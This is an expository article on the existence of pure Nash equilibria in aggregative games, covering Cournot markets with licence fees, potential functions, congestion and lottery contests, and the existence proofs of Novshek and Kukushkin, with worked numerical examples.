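# Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Games: Potential Functions and Best-Reply Dynamics

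## Aggregative games, best replies and the problem of existence

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on the player's own strategy and a single summary of everyone's strategies, usually their sum or average. In wheat farming, for example, a farm's profit depends on how much it grows and on the market price, which depends on the total harvest but not on how much each farm contributed.

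A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a numerical payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. In the simplest aggregative games a strategy is itself a number, such as an output or a contribution. Let x_i be player i's strategy, s_i the sum of the other players' strategies, and X = x_i + s_i the sum of all strategies. A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's payoff given what the others do. A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per player, without randomising, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. In an aggregative game a player's payoff depends on the others' strategies only through s_i, so the best reply is a function of one number, r_i(s_i), however many players there are.

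Soundy, Irfan and Chan, in *Pure Nash Equilibrium and Strong Nash Equilibrium Computation in Additive Aggregate Games*, credit the idea of aggregative games to a 1970 work by the economist Reinhard Selten. The English name came later. Corchón still wrote of "market games" in *Comparative Statics for Market Games* (1993), and "aggregative games" appeared in the title of Corchón's *Comparative statics for aggregative games* (1994).

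Many situations besides markets have this form. Neighbours who pay towards a shared streetlight each care about their own bill and the total raised. A country benefits from its own emissions but is harmed by total world emissions. A driver's journey time depends on their route and how much traffic there is.

### Three firms and one price

The running example is Cournot competition, after the French economist who described it in 1838: firms choose quantities, and the market then sets the price. Three firms choose outputs x_1, x_2 and x_3, each between 0 and 1/2. The price is 1 − X, and production costs nothing. (The price formula applies even when X exceeds 1 and the price turns negative. If the price stopped at zero instead, three firms flooding the market would count as an equilibrium, since no single firm could lift the price.)

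Firm i earns x_i(1 − s_i − x_i). As a function of x_i this is an upside-down parabola that crosses zero at x_i = 0 and at x_i = 1 − s_i, so it peaks halfway between them. The best reply is therefore

r(s) = (1 − s)/2.

A firm alone in the market produces 1/2, so no firm would want to exceed the cap of 1/2. At an equilibrium 2x_i = 1 − s_i, or equivalently x_i = 1 − X. Since 1 − X is the same for all three firms, their outputs are equal, and x = 1 − 3x gives x = 1/4. The price is then 1/4 and each firm earns 1/16, or 0.0625. A firm that alone raised its output to 0.3 would lower the price to 0.2 and earn 0.06. Cutting its output to 0.2 would also earn it 0.06.

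### Existence by a fixed point

With less convenient demand and cost curves, there may be no formula for an equilibrium, and it's no longer obvious that an equilibrium exists. The standard method of proof comes from Nash (1949), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. It uses a map that sends each profile, meaning a list of one strategy per player, to the set of profiles in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the original profile. Nash said that each profile in this set "counters" the original. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of the map.

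The fixed point comes from a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) gives a form of it for a map that sends each point of a convex, compact set to a subset of that set. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so a convex set of numbers is an interval. Compact here means bounded and including its own edges. The map has a fixed point if it sends every point to a non-empty convex set and its graph is closed. A closed graph here means that if outputs y_1, y_2, … are best replies to a sequence of profiles, and both sequences converge, then the limiting output is a best reply to the limiting profile.

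In Nash's setting, players choose among finitely many options and may randomise. This makes their strategy sets convex, and any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. Without randomisation, convexity has to come from the game itself. The usual theorem, which appears as an exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, is that a pure Nash equilibrium exists if every strategy set is a non-empty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space, and every payoff is continuous in all strategies and quasi-concave in the player's own. A payoff is quasi-concave if, for any two strategies y and z, any strategy between them earns at least the smaller of what y and z earn. When strategies lie on a line, such a payoff can rise to a peak or plateau and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise again.

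Quasi-concavity makes the set of best replies convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. If y and z are both best replies, each earning a payoff of m, then any strategy between them earns at least m. No strategy earns more than m, so every strategy between them is also a best reply. Continuity ensures that a best reply exists when the strategy set is compact, and it gives the best-reply correspondence a closed graph.

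Without quasi-concavity, a game may have no pure-strategy equilibrium even if its strategy sets are convex and its payoffs continuous. Suppose a pursuer picks a number x_1 from 0 to 1 and an evader picks x_2 from the same interval. The pursuer's payoff is −(x_1 − x_2)² and the evader's is (x_1 − x_2)². The pursuer's best reply is to match the evader's number, while the evader's is 1 if x_1 is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because the two numbers would have to be equal and the evader would then gain by changing hers. Existence fails because at x_1 = 1/2 the evader has two best replies, 0 and 1, and no number between them is a best reply.

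### A fixed cost breaks the proof

Quasi-concavity can also fail in a less contrived example. Suppose each of the three firms must pay 0.09 for a licence if it produces, and nothing if it is idle. The best positive output is still (1 − s)/2, which earns (1 − s)²/4 before the fee. This covers the fee only if (1 − s)/2 is at least 0.3, so a firm produces only if s ≤ 0.4. Its best reply falls from 1/2 to 0.3 as s rises from 0 to 0.4, then drops to 0. At s = 0.4, producing 0.3 and producing nothing both earn zero, so the firm has two best replies. A selection is a rule that picks one best reply wherever a player has several.

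When s = 0.3, an output of 0 earns 0, an output of 0.01 loses about 0.083, and an output of 0.35 earns 0.0325. The payoff falls and then rises, so it isn't quasi-concave.

The payoff isn't continuous either. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, lists this case among the common discontinuities in economics: a Cournot firm with a fixed cost loses nearly all of that cost at tiny outputs and nothing at zero. But the jump matters little here, because replacing the licence with a start-up cost that rises linearly from 0 to 0.09 over the first 0.01 units of output makes the payoff continuous and leaves the best replies unchanged. Some existence theorems also allow jumps. One that Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, which Reny reviews, allows payoffs to jump as they do here but assumes quasi-concavity, the only one of its assumptions that the licence game violates.

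The game has no symmetric pure equilibrium. If all three firms produce 1/4, each faces s = 0.5, earns 0.0625 − 0.09 = −0.0275, and would rather shut down. If all three produce nothing, any one of them could produce 1/2 and earn 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. No other common output is a best reply when the other two firms produce it.

The failure can be seen by plotting a firm's best reply against the output that each of its two rivals produces. A symmetric equilibrium is a point where this curve meets the diagonal. *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses* (Amir and De Castro, 2013) recounts how economists kept rediscovering that a curve that jumps only upwards must still meet the diagonal, while one that jumps downwards can miss it. McManus in 1964 and Roberts and Sonnenschein in 1976 independently used special cases of this fact to prove that symmetric Cournot markets with convex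 costs (each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before) have symmetric equilibria. A licence fee breaks that condition because it makes the first unit cost more than later ones. As each rival's output passes 0.2, the best reply falls from 0.3 to 0, so the curve never meets the diagonal.

The game has a pure Nash equilibrium with unequal outputs, (1/3, 1/3, 0). Each active firm faces s = 1/3, which is below 0.4, so its best reply is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3. The price is 1/3, so the firm takes in 1/9 and keeps about 0.021 after paying for the licence. The idle firm faces s = 2/3. Its best positive output would be 1/6, which would bring in 1/36, or about 0.028, and leave a loss of about 0.062 after the licence, so it stays out.

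The profile (1/2, 0, 0) is also an equilibrium, because a single firm producing 1/2 leaves the others facing s = 0.5, which is too high for either to enter. In any equilibrium, each active firm produces 1 − X, so all active firms produce the same amount, which depends only on how many of them there are. Equilibria exist with one or two active firms, but not with none or three. The game therefore has six pure equilibria, three with one active firm and three with two, although the standard theorem does not apply to it.

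Allowing players to randomise would also solve the existence problem. Glicksberg proved that games with continuous payoffs and compact strategy sets always have a mixed-strategy equilibrium, even without quasi-concavity, and this covers the version with the steep start-up cost. But it is odd to describe a firm as choosing at random whether to enter a market, and as Amir and De Castro note, economists have long preferred pure equilibria in most settings.

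### Replies that rise and replies that fall

The licence game still has some order in it: the more the others produce, the less a firm wants to produce. Players' strategies are strategic substitutes when best replies fall as the others' strategies rise, and strategic complements when best replies rise. Cournot outputs are usually substitutes. Effort on a joint project is often a complement, if each partner's work is worth more when the others pull their weight. (In the chase, the pursuer's best reply rises and the evader's falls, so the game belongs to neither class.)

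For games with strategic complements, existence follows from a theorem that uses order instead of continuity, so best replies may jump any number of times, provided every jump is upward. The theorem is due to the logician Alfred Tarski, and according to Amir and De Castro, Donald Topkis brought it into game theory in the late 1970s. Let F map each profile to the profile of best replies, with a nondecreasing selection for each player who has ties. If x ≤ y in every coordinate, then F(x) ≤ F(y). Consider the set of all profiles x with x ≤ F(x), which contains at least the profile of lowest strategies, and let c be its least upper bound. Every x in the set satisfies x ≤ c, so x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(c). This makes F(c) an upper bound of the set, so c ≤ F(c). Applying F to both sides gives F(c) ≤ F(F(c)), so F(c) is in the set and F(c) ≤ c. Therefore F(c) = c, and c is an equilibrium.

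With substitutes, the argument fails at its first step because F reverses the order, so raising every strategy lowers every best reply. With two players, we can measure one player's strategy in reverse, so that a higher number means a lower output. Both best replies are then increasing, and Tarski's theorem applies. This doesn't work with three players, because every pair would need one player measured in reverse and one not, and at least two of the three must be measured the same way.

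When best replies are decreasing, a game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each choose 0 or 1, and Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. Every best reply is decreasing, but there is no pure equilibrium, because three people can't all choose different numbers when there are only two. This game isn't aggregative, since each player responds to one particular person. Suppose instead that each responds to the sum of the other two players' choices. If they choose 1 when the sum is 0 and choose 0 otherwise, (1, 0, 0) is an equilibrium. If they choose 1 when the sum is 0 or 1 and choose 0 when it is 2, (1, 1, 0) is an equilibrium. Having players respond to a sum seems to restore existence, and William Novshek proved in 1985 that an equilibrium does exist in Cournot markets with decreasing best replies.

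When payoffs aren't quasi-concave, there are two separate problems. One is to find exact equilibria when best replies are monotone, meaning that they either all fall or all rise as the other players' total increases. The main tool is a potential function, a single function of all players' strategies that rises whenever a player moves to a best reply. It also bears on whether players who keep revising their strategies will ever reach an equilibrium.

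The other problem is to find approximate equilibria when best replies follow no such pattern. A player's regret is the most that player could gain by changing strategy alone, and a profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player's regret exceeds ε. In the licence game, 1/4 each is a 0.0275-equilibrium. It is useful here to assume that payoffs are Lipschitz in the average strategy a, meaning that a change in a changes any payoff by at most a constant λ times as much. If n players choose numbers between 0 and 1, one player can shift the average by at most 1/n, and so can shift anyone else's payoff by at most λ/n, which is small when n is large.

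## Potential functions and the aggregative games that have one directly

A potential function can be used to prove that a game has a pure equilibrium without assuming quasi-concavity. It assigns a number P to each strategy profile, and in the basic case P rises whenever a player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Any profile that maximizes P is then a pure Nash equilibrium, because a profitable change by one player would raise P above its maximum.

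If every player has finitely many strategies, there are finitely many profiles, so P must reach a maximum at one of them, and that profile is an equilibrium. Players can also reach an equilibrium by changing strategies one at a time, with each change raising the payoff of the player who makes it. Every such change raises P, so play never returns to an earlier profile and must eventually stop at one where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

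With a continuum of strategies, P might keep rising towards a limit it never reaches. Voorneveld (1996), in *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games*, studied whether equilibria exist in such cases. If the strategy sets are compact and P is continuous, P has a maximum. With compact strategy sets, P can also jump, as long as its value at each profile is at least as high as any limit of its values at nearby profiles.

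### Exact, ordinal, best-reply and pseudo-potentials

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in a 1996 paper. In the strictest version, the game has an exact potential, a function P of all players' strategies that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes strategy. If P is within ε of its upper limit at some profile, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium even if P never reaches that limit.

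When one player changes strategy, an ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as that player's payoff, and stay constant if the payoff does. Its maximisers are still equilibria, and in a finite game every sequence of improving moves still ends. But at a profile that nearly maximises P, a player may still be able to gain a lot by changing strategy.

Mark Voorneveld's best-reply potential, from 2000, is weaker still. With the other players' strategies fixed, the values of x_i that maximise P must be exactly player i's best replies. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) point out in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* that a move that raises a player's payoff without being a best reply may lower P. Improving moves can therefore cycle, but moves to best replies can't, and in a finite game they end at an equilibrium.

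In 2006 Dubey, Haimanko and Zapechelnyuk loosened the condition further in *Strategic complements and substitutes, and potential games*. With a pseudo-potential P, every x_i that maximises P is a best reply, but some best replies may not maximise P. A profile that maximises P is still an equilibrium. When a player has several best replies, moving to one that doesn't maximise P may lower P, so play can cycle. In a finite game, though, a player who isn't at a best reply can always choose one that maximises P, and a chain of such choices leads from any starting point to an equilibrium. Dubey and colleagues proved that aggregative games with strategic substitutes or complements have pseudo-potentials, which they built from best replies rather than payoffs.

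If best replies never cycle in a finite game, an equilibrium exists. This doesn't hold for all infinite games. *Cournot tatonnement and potentials* (Kukushkin, 2014) cites a two-player game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs in which best replies never cycle and there is no equilibrium. With a continuum of strategies, the existence proof therefore depends on P having a maximum.

### The exact potential of the three-firm game

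In the three-firm Cournot game without a licence, firm i's profit is x_i(1 − s_i − x_i), and its derivative in x_i is 1 − 2x_i − s_i. An exact potential must have this same derivative in x_i, for every firm at once. The part 1 − 2x_i involves only firm i, and comes from a term x_i − x_i². For firm 1 the remaining part is −x_2 − x_3, which comes from −x_1·x_2 − x_1·x_3. The term −x_1·x_2 also gives firm 2 the −x_1 that it needs, so each pair of firms should appear once:

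P = (x_1 − x_1²) + (x_2 − x_2²) + (x_3 − x_3²) − x_1·x_2 − x_1·x_3 − x_2·x_3.

At the equilibrium, where each firm produces 1/4, P is 0.375. If one firm raises its output to 0.3, P and that firm's profit both fall by 0.0025.

Total profit differs from P because it subtracts each pair's term twice. A cartel would choose a total output of 1/2, for example 1/6 each, and the firms would earn 1/4 between them instead of the 3/16 they earn in equilibrium. But P is only 1/3 when each firm produces 1/6, and firms that adjust their outputs individually move away from that point, raising P.

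The licence game also has an exact potential. The fee depends only on whether the firm itself produces, so the potential is P minus 0.09 for each active firm. It jumps when a firm's output reaches zero, but it takes the higher value there, so it has a maximum. It equals 0.16 with one firm producing 1/2, about 0.153 with two producing 1/3 each, and 0.105 with three producing 1/4 each. The maximum is therefore at (1/2, 0, 0) and its two rearrangements, which proves that a pure equilibrium exists where the quasi-concavity argument failed.

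The potential is lower at the two-firm equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 0) than at (1/2, 0, 0), but no firm can raise it from there alone, because two firms would have to change their output to reach (1/2, 0, 0). When each firm produces 1/4, a firm that shuts down raises the potential by 0.0275, which equals the regret found earlier. The same construction works for any costs that depend only on a firm's own output. These costs can differ between firms and have any shape, provided that P still reaches a maximum.

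### What happens when demand is curved

The method of matching derivatives leads to a general test, due to Monderer and Shapley. Suppose strategies are numbers in intervals and payoffs u_i are twice continuously differentiable. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every two players i and j and at every profile,

∂²u_i/∂x_i∂x_j = ∂²u_j/∂x_j∂x_i.

The left side is the effect of player j's strategy on player i's marginal payoff, and the right side is the effect of i's strategy on j's. If an exact potential P exists, both sides equal the same second derivative of P. Conversely, if the two sides are equal everywhere, the marginal payoffs are the partial derivatives of a single function, which can be recovered by integrating.

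In the three-firm game both sides equal −1. If the price is instead any smooth function p(X), firm i's marginal profit is p(X) + x_i·p′(X) minus its own marginal cost, and the derivative of this in x_j is p′(X) + x_i·p″(X). For firm j it is p′(X) + x_j·p″(X). These are equal at unequal outputs only if p″(X) = 0, so an exact potential requires linear demand. With p(X) = 1 − X², for example, the two sides are −2X − 2x_i and −2X − 2x_j.

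An ordinal potential may still exist. Suppose all n firms have the same constant unit cost c and no fixed cost, so that firm i earns x_i(p(X) − c). Consider

Q = x_1·x_2· … ·x_n·(p(X) − c).

This is firm i's profit multiplied by the outputs of all the other firms. If those outputs are positive, the multiplier is positive and firm i can't affect it, so Q and the firm's profit always move in the same direction, whatever the shape of the demand curve.

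Q is zero whenever some firm produces nothing, so it is a potential only among profiles where every firm produces. This is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose p is continuous with p(0) above c, and outputs have an upper limit. Then Q is positive somewhere, so at its maximum every firm produces and earns a positive profit. No firm gains by switching to another positive output, and switching to zero would lose its profit. In the three-firm game without a licence, Q is the product of x_1, x_2, x_3 and 1 − X, which add up to 1. Such a product is largest when all four are equal, so each firm produces 1/4.

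This construction fails if firms have different unit costs, because the factor p(X) − c is then no longer common to all of them. It also fails if there is a licence fee. A market with both curved demand and a fee therefore has neither kind of potential directly, and needs one built from the firms' best replies.

### Congestion games

Potentials in game theory go back to Robert Rosenthal, who proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources from a finite collection, such as a route from a network of roads. The delay on a road depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the delays on their route. The aggregate is the list of the number of players on each road.

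Let d(k) be the delay on a road with k users, and let S be the total of d(1) + d(2) + … + d(k) over all roads. When a driver moves from a road with k users to a road with m users, S loses d(k), the driver's old delay, and gains d(m + 1), their new delay. S therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's delay, so −S is an exact potential. This holds even if delays don't increase with traffic.

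Suppose three drivers choose between a narrow road, where the trip takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a wide road, where it always takes 25 minutes. Rosenthal's sum is 75 with nobody on the narrow road, 60 with one driver there, 55 with two and 60 with three. The minimum, with two drivers on the narrow road, is an equilibrium because those two take 20 minutes each and the third would take 30 by joining them. Total driving time is lowest with one driver on the narrow road, at 60 minutes compared with 65 at the equilibrium, so the potential again differs from the players' total payoff.

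Monderer and Shapley proved a converse: any finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. Since a congestion game is finite, every sequence of improving moves ends, though it can take very many steps. The guarantee of a pure equilibrium depends on drivers having the same effect on traffic and suffering the same delays. Igal Milchtaich showed that games in which drivers differ in both ways may have no pure equilibrium.

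### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, players spend effort or money to win a prize, and each player's chance of winning is their share of total spending. Bitcoin mining is an example, since a miner's chance of adding the next block is proportional to its computing power. If player i values the prize at V_i and spends x_i out of a total of X, their expected payoff is V_i·x_i/X − x_i.

If all players value the prize at the same V, the contest is a Cournot game with price V/X and unit cost 1. The product formula gives the ordinal potential x_1·x_2· … ·x_n·(V/X − 1) on profiles where every player spends a positive amount. The game has this potential even though its best replies are not monotone. With V = 1, the best reply to total spending s by the other players is √s − s, which rises until s = 1/4 and then falls to zero at s = 1.

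Ewerhart (2017), in *The lottery contest is a best-response potential game*, proved that the contest also has a best-reply potential. Ghosh and Goldberg use a similar function, which for V = 1 (and with the sign reversed, since they minimise it) is, up to a constant,

P = (the sum of x_i·x_j over all pairs) − X³/3.

The derivative of a player's payoff is s_i/X² − 1. Multiplying it by X² gives s_i − X², which has the same sign. Unlike the original derivative, s_i − X² passes the cross-derivative test, because its derivative in any rival's x_j is 1 − 2X, the same for every player. These expressions are therefore the partial derivatives of a single function, P. When rivals' total spending is positive, the player's payoff and P both rise with the player's own spending up to the best reply and fall beyond it.

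A player's payoff and P can change in opposite directions on other moves. If the others spend 1/4 in total, a player who goes from 0 to 0.7 gains about 0.037, but P falls by about 0.106. But P still works when some players spend nothing, while the product potential is always zero there. The one exception is when all of a player's rivals spend nothing, because the player then has no best reply: any positive amount wins the prize, and half that amount would win it too.

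These potentials no longer exist when players value the prize differently. Ghosh and Goldberg studied two players with a prize of 1 and unit costs of 1 and 1/10, which is equivalent to unequal valuations, and found that best replies can cycle. The low-cost player spends so much that the other drops out, then cuts spending to almost nothing, which brings the rival back in. They had to assume that a player responds to a rival who spends nothing by spending a tiny fixed amount. The contest still has a unique equilibrium, even though it has no potential.

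### Pricing by firms with many products

Nocke and Schutz (2025), in *Oligopoly, Complementarities, and Transformed Potentials*, applied the same factorisation to a harder market, where each firm sells several products and sets all their prices. A firm's profit in such a market is often not quasi-concave. Demand for product i at prices p is

D_i(p) = −h_i′(p_i)·Ψ′(H), where H is the sum of h_j(p_j) over all products.

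Each h_j is positive and falls as product j's price rises, so H is an aggregate of how attractive all the products are. The ratio of demand for two products depends only on their own two prices, a property that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The widely used multinomial logit model of demand has this form. If c_k is the constant unit cost of product k, firm f earns

Ψ′(H) × (the sum of (p_k − c_k)·(−h_k′(p_k)) over its own products).

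The first factor is the same for every firm, and the second depends only on the firm's own prices. The ordinal potential W is the common factor Ψ′(H) multiplied by every firm's own-price factor. The own-price factors are positive because a firm can always do better than choose prices that make its own factor zero or negative.

The existence proof assumes that there are at least two firms, that the logarithm of each h_j is convex, that Ψ is twice differentiable with Ψ′ positive, and that H·Ψ′(H) never falls as H rises. A firm may set an infinite price, which amounts to withdrawing a product. Under these conditions W has a maximum, so a pure equilibrium exists for any division of products among firms and any unit costs.

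Nocke and Schutz proved existence in 2018 by working with the aggregate directly, but only for substitute products. The potential argument also covers complements. It still works with price caps and floors, because W has a maximum on the restricted set of prices. These restrictions can make a firm's set of best replies non-convex, in which case Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

### Searching for an ordinal potential

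All of these ordinal potentials depend on a convenient factorisation of the payoffs, and nobody has a general method for finding an ordinal potential without one. An ordinal potential depends only on the direction of payoff changes. Cubing one player's payoff therefore preserves any ordinal potential but changes the cross-derivatives, so no equation between cross-derivatives that must hold at every profile can characterise ordinal potentials. Voorneveld and Henk Norde found a full characterisation in 1997, but it requires that the game have no improvement cycles of a certain kind and satisfy a condition on orderings, and there is no simple way to check every possible cycle in a continuum of strategies.

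A partial remedy is to transform the payoffs before applying the test for exact potentials. Taking logarithms turns a product of an own factor and a common factor into a sum, so the log-payoffs pass the cross-derivative test wherever payoffs are positive. Nocke and Schutz asked which demand systems allow some increasing transformation, the same for all firms, to give profits an exact potential whatever the unit costs and the ownership of products. Under some technical conditions, they found only two families: the form above, where the logarithm works, and a generalisation of linear demand, where the original profits already have an exact potential.

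Ewerhart (2017), in *Ordinal Potentials in Smooth Games*, approached the problem from the other side, by finding conditions that any game with an ordinal potential must satisfy. Take an equilibrium inside the strategy sets, where each player's payoff curves strictly downwards in their own strategy. Suppose player 1's best reply rises with player 2's strategy, while player 2's falls with player 1's. Draw a tiny square around the equilibrium and start at the corner where x_1 is low and x_2 is high:

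- Player 1 faces a high x_2, so their best reply is above the equilibrium value, and they gain by moving from low to high.
- Player 2 now faces a high x_1 and gains by moving from high to low.
- Player 1 faces a low x_2 and gains by moving back to low.
- Player 2 faces a low x_1 and gains by moving back to high, which returns play to where it started.

Each player gains by moving to the opposite side of the square because, this close to the equilibrium, the payoff is almost a parabola, and the opposite side is nearer its peak. An ordinal potential would have to rise on each of the four moves around the square and return to its starting value, which is impossible. So if the game has an ordinal potential, the two best-reply slopes can't have opposite signs at such an equilibrium.

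With three or more players, Ewerhart found further conditions on the products of slopes around a cycle of players. These conditions add nothing in a game where payoffs depend on the sum of strategies, because a player responds in the same way to every rival. The only remaining requirement is that at each interior equilibrium of this kind, all best replies rise with the others' total or all fall, apart from any that are flat.

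The lottery contest illustrates the condition. When two players with valuations V_1 and V_2 compete and everyone else spends nothing, the slopes of their best replies at the two-player equilibrium are (V_1 − V_2)/(2V_2) and (V_2 − V_1)/(2V_1). These slopes have opposite signs unless the valuations are equal, so a lottery contest has no ordinal potential if two of its players value the prize differently. For lottery contests the condition is also sufficient, because the game has the product potential when all valuations are equal.

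In general the test is only a necessary condition, so a game can pass it and still have no ordinal potential. Nocke and Schutz note that the test also has to be carried out at an equilibrium. It can therefore spare someone a futile search for a potential, but it can't be used to prove that an equilibrium exists.

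## Finding an equilibrium from the total

An older proof that equilibria exist uses no potential. It starts from the total X and looks for strategies that are consistent with it.

A player's backward reply b_i(X) is the set of strategies x_i that are best replies when the other players' strategies sum to X − x_i. A profile is an equilibrium if each player's strategy belongs to b_i(X), where X is the profile's total. An equilibrium total is therefore any X that is the sum of one strategy from each player's b_i(X). The search is over a single number, however many players there are. *Aggregate comparative statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) traces the idea to Selten's 1970 work.

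In the three-firm game without a licence, solving x = (1 − (X − x))/2 for x gives the backward reply b(X) = 1 − X for totals between 1/2 and 1. Above 1 the backward reply is 0. Below 1/2 no backward reply exists, because even a firm with no rivals would bring the total up to 1/2. In equilibrium the three firms' replies add up to the total, so 3(1 − X) = X and X = 3/4.

With the licence fee, a firm produces only if its rivals produce at most 0.4. An active firm's backward reply is still 1 − X, so its rivals produce 2X − 1. This must lie between 0 and 0.4, so the reply exists only for totals from 0.5 to 0.7. An idle firm's rivals produce the whole total, so 0 is a backward reply whenever X is at least 0.4. With k active firms, k(1 − X) = X gives totals of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Since 3/4 exceeds 0.7, the only equilibria are the six with one or two active firms.

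### Lowering the total

The licence game has few enough cases to check by hand. Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, a working paper that became the 1985 article, proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of firms with almost any costs. The assumptions are:

- The price p(X) is continuous and reaches zero at some finite total. Below that total it is strictly decreasing and twice continuously differentiable.
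- At every such total, p′(X) + X·p″(X) ≤ 0.
- A firm's cost never falls as its output rises, and where the cost jumps it takes the lower value, as a licence fee does at zero output.

Under the condition on p, a firm's marginal revenue never rises when its rivals produce more. The derivative of marginal revenue with respect to s_i is, as before, p′(X) + x_i·p″(X). It is linear in x_i, so if it is zero or negative at both x_i = 0 and x_i = X, it is zero or negative everywhere between them. At 0 it equals p′(X), and at X it is the expression in Novshek's condition. Both p = 1 − X and p = 1 − X² satisfy the condition, so the theorem covers a market with curved demand and a licence fee, which has neither of the direct potentials.

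Best replies then fall as rivals' output rises. Suppose a firm does better with a larger output than a smaller one when its rivals produce a lot. If they produce less, the same increase in output adds at least as much revenue and costs the same, so the larger output is still better. This argument works for any cost function, which is why Novshek has to assume so little about costs.

Novshek's proof begins at the total where the price reaches zero. Every firm's backward reply there is 0, so the replies add up to less than the total. The proof then lowers the total and tracks each firm's backward reply, which stays the same or grows. If the sum of the replies equals the total, the firms are at an equilibrium.

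In the licence game, all firms stay at 0 until the total falls to 0.7, where 0.3 becomes a second backward reply. Novshek takes the firms in order and moves each one up to its largest new reply, unless that would push the sum above the total. Firms 1 and 2 each move to 0.3, which brings the sum to 0.6. Firm 3 stays at 0 because moving to 0.3 would bring the sum to 0.9. As the total falls further, the two active firms' replies grow until their sum equals the total at 2/3.

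A firm that stays behind can cause a problem later, because its old reply may not exist at lower totals. Firm 3 has no backward reply once the total is below 0.4. But it stayed at 0 because the other two firms were already producing more than 0.4, and their replies only grow as the total falls, so the sum of the replies must equal the total before the total falls to 0.4. The same reasoning works whenever best replies, apart from their jumps, never fall by more than one unit for each extra unit that rivals produce.

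Steeper best replies need another step. Suppose the price is 2 − X and there are two firms. Firm 2 can make up to 0.3 at no cost, and always makes 0.3. Firm 1 can make up to 1 at a cost of 1.5x_1 − 0.75x_1², so its marginal cost falls with output. Its best reply is 1 − 2s_1 until s_1 reaches 1/2, and 0 beyond that. At totals between 1/2 and 1 its backward replies are 0 and 2X − 1, and below 1/2 it has none. When the total comes down to 1, firm 1 could move to an output of 1, but the outputs would then sum to 1.3, which is more than the total, so it stays at 0. The sum is still only 0.3 when the total reaches 1/2, below which 0 is no longer a backward reply for firm 1.

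Novshek then raises the total again. The other firms retrace their paths, while the firm that ran out of replies follows its rising path. In this example, firm 1 follows 2X − 1. The sum of replies is below the total at 1/2 and above it at 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. Solving 2X − 1 + 0.3 = X gives a total of 0.7, with outputs of 0.4 and 0.3.

In general, the other firms' replies may jump as the total rises again, but only downwards. Such a jump widens the gap between the total and the sum, so the gap can close only gradually. The firm that is changing course may also have to cross a jump in its own best reply, passing through outputs that aren't best replies. The gap can't close during this crossing, because the firm's output and the total rise by equal amounts while the other firms' outputs don't rise.

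### How far the demand condition can be relaxed

The condition on p can fail harmlessly at some outputs, such as one that no firm would ever choose. But Novshek showed that if it fails at an output that earns more revenue than every smaller output, for some amount produced by rivals, then there is a set of firms whose costs satisfy the assumptions and whose market has no equilibrium.

The set of firms consists of one large firm, whose backward reply b_1 rises slightly with the total X, and many identical small firms that each make either a tiny amount e or nothing. The small firms are willing to do either only when the total lies in a window of width e. Above the window, none of them produces and the sum of the replies is less than the total. Below it, all of them produce and the sum is greater than the total. Inside the window, the small firms must together make X − b_1(X). Because b_1 rises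 with X, this amount varies by slightly less than e across the window, so it can fail to equal any multiple of e, in which case there is no equilibrium. If b_1 were constant or falling, the amount would vary by at least e and would have to equal a multiple of e somewhere in the window.

An equilibrium may not exist even with constant unit costs and no fixed costs, as Novshek shows with an example of two firms. The price is 2 − X until total output X reaches 0.99, stays almost flat at just over 1 until X is about 5.26, and then collapses. Firm 1's unit cost, 881/800, is above the flat price, and firm 2's, 381/400, is below it. When firm 1's output passes 0.0525, firm 2's best reply jumps from about 0.5 to about 5.2. Firm 1 then leaves the market, firm 2 cuts back to about 0.5, and firm 1 returns, so no pair of outputs is an equilibrium.

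### Kukushkin's repair

Novshek's proof lists the totals at which new replies appear and handles them from the highest down. But a best reply can have infinitely many jumps, and these totals can accumulate so that the list never gets past some point. Novshek covered this case in a short addition to the proof. According to Acemoglu and Jensen, Nikolai Kukushkin identified a "countability problem" in the argument in 1994. They avoid listing the jumps by using Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory, to obtain a longest interval of totals on which suitable paths exist.

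Kukushkin's 1994 proof establishes the result first for strategies that are integers from 0 to some m, then for arbitrary integers, and finally for real numbers. With integers, the total falls one unit at a time, so its values cannot accumulate at a point. The result extends to real numbers because a decreasing best reply is still decreasing after rounding down to a grid. The game on each grid has an equilibrium, and as the grid gets finer, some sequence of these equilibria converges. If strategy sets are compact and best replies have a closed graph, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

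The theorem applies to any aggregative game in which each player has a selection that never rises with the others' total. It doesn't depend on prices or costs, and strategy sets needn't be intervals. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, wrote that one could legitimately doubt whether Novshek's original text contained a proof in the true sense, while admiring "the mysterious beauty of the construction". Kukushkin's version does prove the theorem.

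### Shares and unique equilibria

Working from the total can also show that a game has only one equilibrium. A potential with a single maximum doesn't settle this.

Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, divide a player's backward reply by the total to get the player's share, b_i(X)/X. At an equilibrium the shares add up to 1. If each share falls as the total rises, their sum also falls, so it can equal 1 at no more than one total.

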